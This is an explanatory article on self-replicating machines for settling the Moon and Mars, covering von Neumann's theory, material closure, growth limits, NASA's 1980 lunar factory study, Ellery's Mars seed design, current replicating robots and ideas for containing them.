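# Self-replicating robots for settling other planets, and how to contain them if they escape

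## What is a self-replicating machine, and how fast could one multiply?

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, builds copies of itself that can in turn build copies. The definition includes bacteria and computer viruses, but proposals for settling other planets mostly concern factories and robots that would run on sunlight and use local rock as raw material. Sending an industry big enough to support a town on Mars would take an enormous number of launches, but a seed, the first small set of machines to land at a site, might take only a handful because everything else would be built from local materials. For that to work, a machine has to be able to build a complete copy of itself, and the copies have to accumulate fast enough to justify the effort.

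### A machine in a store of parts

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes two old arguments that no machine could copy itself. The first is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, just as an assembly line makes cars but no number of cars could build an assembly line. The second is that a machine would need a description of itself to make a copy. Because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, which would need another, and so on without end.

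The mathematician John von Neumann answered both arguments in lectures in 1948 and 1949. After von Neumann died, Arthur Burks edited his work on the subject into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The 1948 version had eight kinds of part: four that pass on or combine signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts on a signal, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The machine identifies a part by touching it and running a few tests, such as whether it carries a signal, which a girder does not, or shortens, as a muscle does. The machine also carries a tape made of a chain of girders, in which a joint with a side-piece stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0. Burks called this the kinematic model, because it deals with moving and joining things and ignores force and energy.

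Apart from its tape, the machine has three units. The constructor, A, builds whatever the tape describes. It is a universal constructor, which means that with the right tape it can build any machine that consists of the available parts, itself included. The copier, B, duplicates tapes. The controller, C, switches A and B on and off. The tape holds a description of A, B and C together, and one cycle runs like this:

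1. C switches on B. B takes in the tape and turns out two identical copies, piece by piece, without acting on any of the instructions.
2. C switches on A. A works through one copy as a list of building steps: catch a part, test it, throw it back if it is the wrong one, join it on if it is right. This uses up that copy of the tape and leaves a second A, B and C.
3. C fastens the remaining copy of the tape to the new machine and cuts the two of them loose from the parent.
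4. The new machine starts up. In the version that Freitas and Gilbreath give, the parent's final instruction is to switch on its offspring's tape.

Burks added that population growth depends on how many copies of the tape B makes. With two, the line continues but the parent is left without a tape, so no more than one machine can reproduce at a time. If B makes three, the parent can reproduce again, and the population doubles.

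The infinite regress disappears because the machine uses the tape twice. The engineer Eric Drexler wrote that it reads its instructions "first as commands to be obeyed, and then as data to be copied" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). The machine builds a new A, B and C by following the commands, then makes the offspring's tape by copying its own, so the tape doesn't need to describe itself. Copying works the same way whatever the tape contains, so a longer tape takes longer to copy but doesn't need a more complicated copier.

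Von Neumann had B copy a tape instead of copying the machine directly because a tape stays still while it is inspected. Inspecting a working machine means prodding it, which sets off reactions that change the machine.

Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it do not have this limit. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. It may well be lower for a machine designed to do less. McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle cite, objected that the ability to build anything is absurd overkill for a machine that only has to build itself.

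Biologists later found much the same arrangement in living cells. Ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions, as A does; the enzyme DNA polymerase copies DNA without interpreting it, as B does; and DNA is the tape. This is strong evidence that the logic works, but it doesn't show that engineers can do the same in metal. Von Neumann never finished designing the kinematic machine. He worked in detail on a version on a grid of squares, where he could do rigorous mathematics. That machine and its tape need roughly 200,000 squares, and according to Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *From Idea to Reality*, nobody ran even a simplified one on a computer until 1995. Neither the kinematic machine nor the grid version has a fuel supply or a way to repair itself.

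### Copying, manufacturing and evolving

Von Neumann also saw that if the tape describes some extra object, D, the machine will make a D along with each copy of itself. On Mars, D might be a solar panel or a length of pipe. He then considered random errors on the tape. An error in the description of A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile. But if the error is in the description of D, the offspring reproduces normally and passes the altered D on to all its descendants. This is an inherited mutation, which is enough for evolution to start.

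Taylor and Dorin, in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, sort the field by which of these abilities a designer wants. Standard-replicators make faithful copies of themselves. Evo-replicators can also pass on heritable changes, so natural selection acts on them. Maker-replicators are general-purpose factories that copy themselves mainly to add manufacturing capacity. Von Neumann wanted a single machine that could both evolve and manufacture. Artificial life researchers want machines that evolve. People who plan mines and settlements want maker-replicators, and they treat evolution as a danger to design out, because machines that change over generations may stop doing what their owners sent them to do.

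These labels describe what designers intend, though. A maker-replicator whose tape picks up errors will evolve even if no one meant it to, unless something catches the errors.

It is less settled what counts as self-replication. A growing crystal copies its own pattern, and von Neumann excluded crystals by requiring heritable mutation, which taken strictly would also exclude a machine that copied itself perfectly. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Arthur W., 2026) still seeks a better definition, based on how information moves inside the system. For practical purposes, it is more useful to recognize, as Taylor and Dorin do in *The Next Evolution*, that things reproduce only in a suitable environment. A replicator can be simple if its surroundings provide most of what it needs, as the floating parts do for von Neumann's machine. One that has to reproduce in many kinds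 of place must control more of the process itself and will be more complicated. This is somewhat reassuring about escape, because a machine that could thrive anywhere would also be the hardest to build.

### Closure

The kinematic model is weak as an engineering design because it assumes a supply of ready-made parts, such as girders, and the Moon has only rock and dust. Closure is the share of its own materials, parts and assembly work that a replicating system can supply without outside help. *Feasibility*, the engineering chapter of the NASA study, considers closure of matter, energy and information. To achieve all three, a system must obtain and shape every material it consists of, generate enough power in a usable form, and direct all the work. A system can lack one kind of closure and still have the others. For example, a factory that people steer by radio from Earth depends on them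 for information, but its machinery still multiplies. Even a fully closed system takes in ore and sunlight from its surroundings.

It is hard to complete the list of parts that the system must make for itself, because every machine an engineer adds to make a missing part has parts of its own. The list grows forever if each part requires more than one new part on average, but eventually stops growing if the average is below one. At an average of 0.5, the final list is twice as long as the original, and at 0.9 it is ten times as long.

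Freitas and Merkle cite the factories of the United States as evidence that the list can converge for real machinery, because together those factories can make everything that factories contain. They also mention Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, where ore, coal and rubber came in at one end and finished cars left at the other. River Rouge is the weaker example, because it made cars rather than copies of itself. The national economy does prove the principle, but only on its own scale and with its whole workforce included. The NASA team conceded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be, and size is the main problem for a seed that has to fit on a rocket.

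With raw materials the team could put numbers on the difficulty. For each chemical element they defined an extraction ratio,

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the local soil, and E is the efficiency of extraction. R is then the number of kilograms of soil that the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of machine. Take a machine that is 1 per cent copper. The soil of the Moon's dark plains contains about 14 parts per million of copper, and at the team's assumed efficiency of 93 per cent, R comes to nearly 750. One per cent of aluminium, which is plentiful there, gives an R of only 0.16. If the factory extracts everything it needs from the same stream of soil, the hardest element to get sets the workload.

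The choice of elements therefore greatly affects how much soil a machine needs to copy itself. A machine with the 84 elements of American industry needed 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to reach full closure, while a design with 18 elements needed 45. In every case, reaching 90 per cent closure took only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The team concluded that it might make more sense to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest. Engineers call these imports vitamin parts, by analogy with vitamin C, which people need but cannot make. Microchips are the main example, because the equipment for making a few ounces of them weighs many tons. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, also favours simplicity over sophistication for the sake of closure, but he argues that lunar and asteroid material together would allow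 full physical closure.

A system at 99 per cent closure still depends on imports. A 100-tonne machine would need a tonne of imported parts for every copy, and without them it would produce only unfinished machines. Importing only those parts cuts freight a hundredfold compared with shipping whole machines, but the number of copies can never exceed the number of tonnes delivered. Ten tonnes a year allows ten new machines a year, so the population grows linearly. For it to keep doubling, the deliveries would have to double as well. Whoever controls the deliveries therefore controls how many machines are built, provided the machines can't find or make a substitute for the imported parts.

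### Doubling, and what slows it

Suppose that a seed does have full closure. If every machine takes a time T to build one copy, and each copy starts work at once, the number of machines after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start. Take a single 100-tonne seed and a T of one year. There are 3,200 tonnes of machinery after five years, 102,400 after ten and about 3.3 million after fifteen. After twenty years the figure is 100 × 2^20, or about 105 million tonnes. Half of that appears in the last year alone, so a decision to stop that comes one year late comes at twice the size.

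The NASA team assumed the same mass and copying time for its lunar factory but calculated half as many units, 524,288 after twenty working years, because it set aside the first year for unpacking. Its table allows two calendar years for each working year, so reaching that number would take forty calendar years.

The number of machines depends heavily on how they copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle compare several schemes over twenty cycles. Plain doubling gives about a million machines. If each new machine must spend a cycle maturing before it can copy, as in Fibonacci's rabbit problem, the total is nearer ten thousand. If every lathe and furnace instead starts work before the rest of the factory is finished, the population can multiply by as much as 2.72 per cycle, reaching nearly half a billion.

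The copying time is the number of assembly steps needed to make a copy divided by the number of steps the machine performs per second. *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, a paper on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, explains that adding a second constructor arm to double the building speed gains nothing if it also doubles the machine's complexity.

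No real population follows the formula for ever. Energy is one limit. The NASA seed needed about 1.7 megawatts, so 2^20 of them would need 1.8 terawatts, roughly 9 per cent of the 20 terawatts that Ellery gives for human civilisation. The machines would have to build all the solar panels to collect it. They would also have to process 4.7 billion tonnes of ground to make 105 million tonnes of machinery, at 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine.

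Crowding and travel speed also limit how fast machines can multiply. If square machines sit in a tight block and each takes its materials from the ground beside it, those in the middle soon have neighbours on every side and nowhere to put a copy. Only the machines at the edge go on copying. Because the edge grows more slowly than the area, the population then rises with the square of time instead of doubling. Freitas and Merkle report that the doubling stops after four generations for squares and five for hexagons. The NASA team thought that designers could delay this by leaving channels for materials to reach the interior. Scattering several seeds far apart would also help. Travel speed sets a firmer limit. Interstellar probes can't spread faster than they travel, however quickly they copy themselves, so their numbers eventually grow only as fast as the volume of space they have reached.

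Wear is the brake that enthusiasts most easily forget. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, models a settlement's stock of equipment K with the equation

dK/dt = P − δK

where P is the new equipment that enters service each year and δ is the fraction that wears out for good. In his reference case, with 3,000 tonnes of new equipment a year, wear stretches the build from 9 years to about 13. At 1,000 tonnes a year the build never finishes, because the stock levels off at P/δ, where every new machine merely replaces a dead one. A replicator escapes that ceiling as long as its output rises with its numbers, but it still pays. If the equipment in the 100-tonne example wore out at 10 per cent a year, the total after twenty years would be about 14 million tonnes instead of 105 million. If machines wore out faster than they copied, the population would shrink.

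Ecologists often combine such limits in the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where r is the unhindered growth rate and K here is the largest population that the surroundings can support. The curve is S-shaped, but for a long time it looks almost like plain doubling. At a tenth of the maximum, the population still grows at 90 per cent of its unhindered rate. The NASA team estimated that about 3 billion seeds would cover the Moon. If the machines doubled every year without interruption, they would occupy less than a tenth of the surface in year 28 and run out of room in year 32. The grey goo scenario, in which microscopic replicators multiply without control and destroy life on Earth, assumes the same doubling with a much shorter copying time.

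## Who proposed sending replicators to other planets, and when did escape become a worry?

People feared self-reproducing machines long before anyone had a use for them. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving much faster than living things and would become humanity's masters. He recommended destroying them all while that was still possible. Taylor and Dorin, in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, name Marshall and Eliot as the other Victorian pioneers of the idea, and many novelists took it up after 1900. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", factory-made workers kill almost everyone on Earth, then discover that they can't make more of themselves because the instructions have burned. Butler and Čapek worried about machines replacing people much more than about how many machines there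 might be.

Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, describes a network of automatic factories that has kept running since a five-year war. The survivors want to control industry again, but they have no way to tell the factories that the war is over. Each factory stays within its own district, but nothing limits the network as a whole, and it has already used up half a dozen basic minerals. At the end of the story, a factory is shooting out small capsules that start to build new factories where they land. The machines never rebel, but keep following an order that made sense when it was given and that nobody can now withdraw.

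### Dyson's thought experiments

The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined self-reproducing spacecraft in 1929, as Taylor and Dorin note in *More Recent Developments*, but the next proposals were for machines on Earth. In 1956 Edward Moore suggested artificial plants that would float in the sea, copy themselves using dissolved minerals and sunlight, and swim to a factory to be harvested. Freitas and Gilbreath, who describe the scheme, note that nations would have to agree on who could grow what and where, and that a plant designed to collect gold would soon make gold nearly worthless. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse published a plan for a "technical germ-cell" in 1967 and began building an assembly machine, which he abandoned in 1974. He wanted to keep the instructions outside the machine because he thought this would be the most practical design.

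In 1970 the physicist Freeman Dyson described using replicators on another planet. In a lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, he called Mars a large piece of real estate with no economic value, because it lacked water and warmth. Saturn's moon Enceladus had plenty of ice, which he estimated at about a twentieth of the mass of the Earth's oceans.

In Dyson's story, a small rocket lands one replicator on Enceladus. The replicator builds its offspring from the moon's ice and dirt, using the faint sunlight for energy. The offspring are small sailboats that the pressure of sunlight pushes through space. A catapult launches each one with a block of ice aboard, which takes only a gentle push because the moon's gravity is weak. The sailboats escape Saturn's gravity and then coast towards the Sun until they meet Mars, where the ice falls as a constant shower of meteors. The air warms, the ground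 thaws, and a few years later it rains. Dyson thought Enceladus held enough ice to keep Mars warm for ten thousand years.

That is about 7 trillion tonnes of ice a year, which shows why he wanted machines that copy themselves. If each sailboat carried a tonne, no space agency could build enough of them, but a single replicator could reach that number in 43 doublings. The only limit in the story is the supply of ice. Settlers on Mars would presumably want the meteors to stop eventually, but ships already years into the journey would be hard to recall.

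Dyson's next machine is a by-product of the Enceladus project, for use in deserts on Earth. It takes silicon and aluminium from ordinary rock, draws the little moisture it needs from the air, and turns sunlight into electricity. It also builds the power lines. Dyson was looking for a way round the high capital cost of solar power: once the owner has a prototype and some land, the machine supplies the rest of the equipment. He reckoned that the descendants of one machine could easily produce a hundred times the total power output of the United States. (Freitas and Gilbreath, summarising a version that he published in 1979, give ten times.)

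He foresaw that people would object to the ugliness. In the story, Congress eventually lets the machine multiply, on condition that each one records what its site looked like and restores the landscape if its owners abandon the place. This may be the first legal safeguard proposed for a replicator, but it only covers cleanup. It doesn't limit how many machines there can be or where they can go, so a machine that strayed onto a farm could still comply by recording what the farm looked like. It also depends on the machine still working and following its program.

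Dyson also imagined an industrial kit for developing countries. For a small down payment, a government would buy an "egg" that grows within a few years into a complete set of basic industries, with transport and communications, built to the buyer's specifications. The seller's guarantee would hold only if the buyer separated people from the growing machines by keeping the people out of the area. Once the system had grown, the buyer could interfere with it or modify it at will.

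### Human control and ecological disaster

On 16 May 1972 Dyson gave a lecture in London in honour of Bernal and named it after Bernal's 1929 book. In *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil* (1972), he predicted that engineers would learn in the next century to build an egg machine whose descendants could put up cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He said the programs would "remain always under human control", but in the next paragraph he warned that the technology, if used unwisely, "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster".

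Both statements can be true if the disaster comes from machines doing what people asked. Obedient machines could wreck a sea floor because their owners wanted the minerals. But Dyson assumed, without arguing for it, that people could control the machines, and his warning doesn't cover a machine that stops obeying.

Dyson expected people to restrict the machines on Earth for aesthetic or ecological reasons, and suggested that corals and oysters might collect minerals from the sea more quietly. He thought the Moon, Mars and the asteroids were the right places for replicators, because there they would need only sunlight and rock and would be too far away to threaten the Earth's ecology. The replicators would build floating cities in space and bring in water from the moons of the outer planets, until people could walk on Mars in the open air.

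At least one biologist raised the danger before Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle call perhaps one of the earliest scientists to do so. Ballard (1970) made fun of the Apollo programme by proposing, as a new national goal, a machine that would harvest the oceans and reproduce itself. He did so in *The Rise and Fall of Humanity*, a 1969 lecture that Dartmouth College's alumni magazine printed in March 1970. The machines would overpopulate the sea unless people disposed of the old ones as they came into port, and once the harvest ran out somebody would have to hunt down the last of the "mechanical whales". A better model that could adapt to changes in its surroundings might "get out of hand and start using human beings for raw material".

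Ballard was jokingly describing life, which he called a self-reproducing machine about four billion years old that would tolerate no competition. The joke has a serious basis, because a replicator loose on Earth would have to compete with organisms that already use much of the sunlight and material at the surface and have had a very long time to get good at it.

The story that people tell now, in which robots meant for building on Mars escape from the laboratory before they get there, is harder to date. No early popular text seems to combine the two ideas, and Ballard's lecture involves neither Mars nor a laboratory. Two of the novelists whom Taylor and Dorin single out in *More Recent Developments* each used one of them. In Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), explorers on a distant planet meet swarms of tiny machines that evolved from equipment left behind by an alien ship. In John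 Sladek's comic satire *The Reproductive System* (1968), published two years before Dyson's first lecture, a failing doll company in Utah takes a government grant to develop self-reproducing machines, which eat metal and escape from the laboratory.

### NASA's lunar factory

Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, helped bring Dyson's idea to the agency's planners. According to Freitas and Merkle, a NASA workshop in June 1979 considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting from a 100-tonne payload. An ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, and a self-replicating one less than 20. That September, Frosch credited Dyson in a speech in San Francisco and said that engineers could develop such machines in a decade or so. The leaders of the 1980 summer study had informally decided to avoid full self-replication as too controversial, but Frosch joined the discussions in the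 third week and insisted on including it. Four participants then formed a separate team.

The team settled on a seed of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could carry to the Moon. The number came partly from earlier studies, which had suggested 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that could copy some of their own machinery, and 433 tonnes for a replicator bound for another star. Frosch and others had also been using it in public. A much smaller seed would have been difficult because some equipment works poorly below a certain size. For example, the acid plant for extracting metals has to weigh about a tonne, and the design needs two.

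The seed has eight subsystems, and Freitas and Gilbreath estimate their masses as follows:

| Subsystem | What it does | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Radio beacons that tell mobile robots where they are | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul, level the ground and tow | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements from soil | 15.3 to 76.4 |
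| Fabrication | Casts and cuts parts, makes electronics | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, builds machines and repairs them | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Central computer | Runs the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | A roof of solar cells that supplies the power | 22 |

The estimated total ranges from 63 to 146 tonnes, mostly because of uncertainty about the chemical plant. The power estimates vary even more, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The mass range includes 100 tonnes, but Freitas and Zachary (1981) call the numbers crude and present the design mainly as a proof of principle. The computer is the only part that technology has since made easy. The team wanted 272 billion bits of memory to describe the whole seed, which a cheap memory card can now hold.

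Before the landing, an orbiter maps the site in enough detail to show objects a metre across. Once the seed is down, mobile robots put up a small temporary solar array and set out three beacons, the minimum for fixing a position. Mining robots level the ground, and five paving robots begin laying a floor of cast basalt by melting the soil with focused sunlight, a job that takes a working year. When the floor is big enough, other robots move the computer to its centre, raise the solar canopy, and set up the factory underneath, starting with the chemical plant. The finished seed is a disc 120 metres across, and it grows outwards. The mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it, carry the soil inside, and dump the waste along the pit's inner edge, where the pavers can later extend the floor.

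Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that if all the seed's output went into growth, the factory could make about a million tonnes a year after ten working years and about 4 billion after eighteen, roughly as much as all human industry at the time. Those figures depend on the fastest growth scheme, in which every available machine helps build the next copy. With plain doubling, the team's table gives 51,200 tonnes after ten years, about a twenty-fourth as much.

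Importing parts from Earth is another difficulty. If electronics, ball bearings and other imports make up 5 to 10 per cent of each machine's mass, then in a year when 512 units each build a copy, rockets have to deliver 2,560 to 5,120 tonnes, or 26 to 51 times the mass of the original seed.

In practice the owners might stop the copying much earlier. In one of the study's plans, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making useful products, which leaves 40 factories after three generations. The team wanted to reach a target output without running out of room and materials. The limit wasn't a safety measure, and the study deals with control separately, but the owners would still have a business reason to want copying to end on time.

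Dyson relied on distance for containment, but distance can't protect the Earth during the development programme, because the work would begin there. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would have to do the same to prove that it could also reproduce. The robots would then learn to build other products, and after that to make their own parts from metal bars and sheets. In the final phase, they would work only from soil and ores like those found on the Earth or the Moon. The team left open whether engineers should complete that phase before adapting the machine for the Moon. If they did, a laboratory on Earth would contain a machine that could copy itself using materials from the ground outside.

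Frosch left NASA when the administration changed in 1981, and the agency never funded the programme. A 100-tonne factory could hardly have escaped from a building unnoticed. A laboratory accident became a much more pressing worry once people imagined replicators too small to see, as Drexler did in *Engines of Creation* (1986). According to Freitas and Merkle, the book was also the first to discuss safeguards for them.

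### A seed for Mars

Engineers kept designing seeds without NASA's programme. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed starting on the Moon with simpler machines, which people would operate from Earth and which would make more and more of their own equipment until they needed no help. Ellery and Muscatello (2020), in *Provisioning the Naked Astronaut with Bounty on Mars using Robotic Self-Replicators*, proposed full self-replication from the start. Their "naked" astronauts are people who land on Mars without the equipment to survive there, as they think SpaceX's passengers would under the company's plans.

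Their seed is a 10-tonne rover, a tenth of the mass of NASA's seed, that carries machine tools and collects soil, rock and fluids. It would preferably land before any astronauts leave Earth. It copies itself until there are enough machines, and meanwhile makes diggers, drills, rock crushers, chemical plants, 3D printers and robot arms that the expedition can use later. The machines then make whatever the astronauts need, potentially including the habitat and the rocket that takes them home. Each settler could have 90 cubic metres of living space instead of the 20 on the ship.

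Ellery and Muscatello put the payload for a six-person expedition at 100 tonnes, and estimate that making the surface equipment on Mars would leave only 20 tonnes of life-support supplies to send, mostly water. The expedition wouldn't need many machines. Four doublings would turn the 10-tonne seed into 160 tonnes of machinery, but Elon Musk's proposed colony of a million people would need far more.

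To keep the list of materials short, Ellery and Muscatello's design uses only nine elements: iron, nickel, cobalt, tungsten, selenium, silicon, carbon, hydrogen and chlorine. Steel replaces aluminium, and wires of nickel or an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy replace copper. Vacuum tubes replace microchips, because a machine on Mars could make them from a few metals and glass. The tubes are the weakest part of the design. If each bit of memory the NASA team asked for needed a one-gram tube, the memory alone would weigh 272,000 tonnes. Ellery and Muscatello therefore need either a much simpler control program or another way to store it.

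They reject imported parts because they think a machine that copies less than 100 per cent of itself isn't self-replicating, and that importing the motors and electronics avoids the hardest part of the problem. But they leave out life support, space suits, food and medicine, which they regard as specialist work, so the machines would be independent of Earth well before the settlers were.

Full independence would make the machines less safe, because their owners could no longer stop the copying by withholding parts. On the other hand, a machine designed for Mars might do badly on Earth. To simplify the supply of ores, Ellery and Muscatello leave out several ingredients that protect steel from rust, since machines on Mars would not be exposed to liquid water and oxygen. This would also handicap a machine that got loose in a wet climate.

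The danger they do discuss is evolution. In their conclusion, they accept that machines multiplying at this rate could evolve beyond human control, but they say that spare copies of the instructions and codes that detect and correct errors can suppress evolution as much as engineers choose.

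## How close is anyone to building one?

Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. Since the 1950s, researchers have built several machines that copy themselves, but all of them have needed parts or materials that people prepared. While planning his own, Konrad Zuse suggested a way to compare such machines. He used the German word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a self-reproducing machine needs from outside, such as materials, energy, tools and finished parts. As *More Recent Developments* explains, he thought a machine's independence depended on how complicated its frame had to be.

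### Copying from ready-made parts

The simplest example has no motor or computer. In the late 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, the mathematician, made plywood blocks with hooks on them, lined them up in a tray and shook it from side to side. Loose blocks only knocked against each other, however long the shaking lasted. But when the Penroses added a pair already hooked together, it tilted the blocks next to it so that they hooked together too. A pair could have either of two arrangements, and it produced only copies of its own arrangement. The copies could make further copies as long as loose blocks remained. However, the pairs could only copy themselves, and all the energy came from the shaking.

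Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University went much further with a robot they described in *Nature* in 2005, a stack of four 10-centimetre cubes. Each cube had two halves that could swivel against each other, electromagnets for gripping other cubes, and a computer that held the whole copying program. The stack bent over, picked up new cubes from fixed feeding points and piled them up beside itself. It couldn't reach over another robot of its own height, so the unfinished copy had to bend and help with the last steps. The robot made one complete copy in about two and a half minutes. The copy had the same parts and program, so it could in principle have copied itself too, but people had to restock the feeding points and the power came through the table.

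Amira Abdel-Rahman, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has designed robots that can build copies of themselves as well as other things. According to Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, a typical one looks like a big inchworm and carries magnetic parts into place. A computer program works out how many robots a job needs, then assigns each one to work on the structure, on a copy of itself or on a bigger robot. The robots can make copies without anyone steering them, but they need parts that someone has already made.

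In 2025 Lipson's laboratory, by then at Columbia University, published work on what it called robot metabolism. The robots are made of bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnets at both ends. Single bars crawled and joined into flat shapes, which folded themselves into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up another bar, used it as a walking stick, and went downhill about two-thirds faster. One robot also helped another form its three-dimensional shape. No robot built a full copy of itself from loose bars, so this is growth and assistance more than replication. It still matters for machines that must survive far from a workshop, because a robot that can take parts from a broken neighbour needs fewer new ones.

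In all these robots, the parts are nearly as sophisticated as the finished machine. Each Cornell cube already contained a motor and a computer, so most of the difficult manufacturing was done before the experiment began.

The RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005, by contrast makes many of its own parts but can't put them together. The first version printed roughly half of the parts for another printer, not counting nuts and bolts, by laying down melted plastic in layers. People bought the motors, metal rods and electronics, and assembled everything by hand. In May 2008 a printer built from printed parts made its first part for a machine of the next generation. Bowyer's group gave the plans away, and in 2011 it estimated that people had built about 4,500 printers in two and a half years. That is far more copies than any of the autonomous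 robots has made, and it happened because people wanted the printers and did most of the work.

The longest line of descent among the recent examples is biological. Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported in 2021 that small clumps of frog cells, which move using tiny hairs, could push loose cells in a dish into piles. A big enough pile became a new moving clump within about five days. Ordinary round clumps lasted two generations at most, because the offspring got smaller until they could no longer make a viable pile. The researchers then used a computer to search for a better shape. It found one that was roughly a ball with a mouth cut into it, like Pac-Man, which extended the line to four generations. But the clumps don't make new cells, so the researchers had to supply fresh ones from frog embryos for every round.

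### From rock to working parts

A seed on the Moon or Mars would have to make its parts from the ground it landed on and then assemble them. The metallurgist Peter Marinko thinks that most writers on the subject cover this in a single sentence. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026), an essay published in July, goes through the steps they leave out. The essay is about spacecraft that would copy themselves at asteroids, so some of his objections apply to a planet better than others.

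Digging up the soil is easier than concentrating the useful elements scattered through it, which the machine must do before it can extract them. Processing plants on Earth let heavy grains sink or float the wanted grains in water, but an asteroid has neither liquid water nor enough gravity. Magnets and electric fields could separate the grains in principle, but Marinko writes that nobody has shown this at industrial scale and that it works poorly on fine, clinging, electrically charged dust. Separation is less difficult on the Moon, which has a sixth of Earth's gravity, and on Mars, which has more than a third and also has ice and a thin atmosphere.

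The machine then has to turn the ore into metal. Iron ore is mostly iron combined with oxygen, and steelworks usually remove the oxygen with carbon, which is scarce on the Moon. The furnace also needs a heat-resistant lining, which is itself baked in a furnace. A seed could bring its first furnace from Earth, but it would have to make the linings for all the others. Marinko knows of no study that has worked out the actual processes for this loop, starting from raw soil and recycling every gas and liquid.

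Refining has made some progress. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells from imitation lunar soil. It melted the soil and passed an electric current through it to separate out iron, silicon and aluminium. This would also help with energy, because a seed has to build new solar panels for every copy. The work is good evidence that lunar soil can be made into solar cells, but people built the reactor on Earth, and a replicator would also need to make another reactor from the soil.

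Once the machine has metal, it has to shape the metal into parts, some of which are very hard to make. The balls in a bearing must be almost perfectly round and all the same size, or the bearing soon wears out. Lubrication is also difficult in a vacuum, where ordinary oils evaporate and bare metal surfaces can weld together. A plain sleeve would be easier to make than a ball bearing but would have more friction and wear.

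Marinko's best example is the coating on electrical wire. Almost all of it is plastic made from oil and gas, which formed from things that lived long ago. Glass, ceramic and mica also insulate, but they are brittle and heavy, and coating a fine wire with them takes completely different processes. An ordinary electric motor contains long coils of insulated wire, so a factory that can refine iron and copper and machine them accurately still can't make one until it can also make a thin, flexible coating.

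Microchips are even harder to make. Marinko calls a modern chip factory arguably the most complex thing humanity has built, and says it needs tens of thousands of specialised inputs. The NASA team planned to import chips and other awkward parts, but he objects that these last few per cent are the hardest to make. He writes that fitting the equipment for making them inside a 100-tonne seed "may be the entire problem".

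Readers of the essay suggested ways round several of these difficulties. Some asteroids contain iron and nickel that are already metallic. A rotating carousel could replace gravity, and silica or glassy soil could insulate wires if the voltages were low. Other asteroids contain a few per cent of carbon compounds, from which a chemical plant could make plastics. One reader recalled that a friend who had researched metalworking in space thought the furnace problem would take a decade or two to solve.

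These ideas may well work individually, but most of them add equipment that the seed must copy. A carousel needs bearings and motors, and a plastics plant needs pumps, valves and storage tanks. The disagreement is about whether the list of parts ever stops growing. No single fix can settle that, so Marinko asked for a flowsheet showing every material and process on the way from rock to finished parts. One reader said drawing one for iron, silicon and plastics would be no problem, but none of the replies included one.

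### Ellery's case that replicators are near

The most confident engineer in the field is Alex Ellery of Carleton University in Canada, one of the two designers of the 10-tonne seed for Mars. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) argues that people are already developing the main technologies. His group has 3D-printed electric motors, and he thinks machines could make such motors from materials available in every star system. The group has also "identified a means" to print neural network circuits, which would replace the microchips, from a similar range of materials.

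The motors matter because a replicator uses them almost everywhere, including in its wheels, drills, pumps, robot arms and printer. If a machine could print them from local materials, it would no longer need one of its main imports. But Ellery's claim is about what the motors could be made of. He hasn't reported mining rock, refining it and making a motor from it, and Marinko doubts that whole process. The circuits are a step further behind, because a way to print them has been identified but not carried out.

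Ellery also argues, reasonably, that the job has become simpler since NASA's time. An early design for an interstellar replicator called for thirteen kinds of equipment, and he looks for ones to merge or drop. An electrochemical process could combine much of the chemical plant with materials processing. A 3D printer makes complicated shapes in one piece, so there is less to assemble. The robot arms that assemble machines could also repair them, and a factory that makes each part only when it needs it can do without a warehouse. These changes shorten the parts list, which is the right approach to closure, but nobody has yet tested the argument by building the factory. For assembly, he cites a 2002 experiment that demonstrated some aspects of how a lunar rover might put together a copy of itself.

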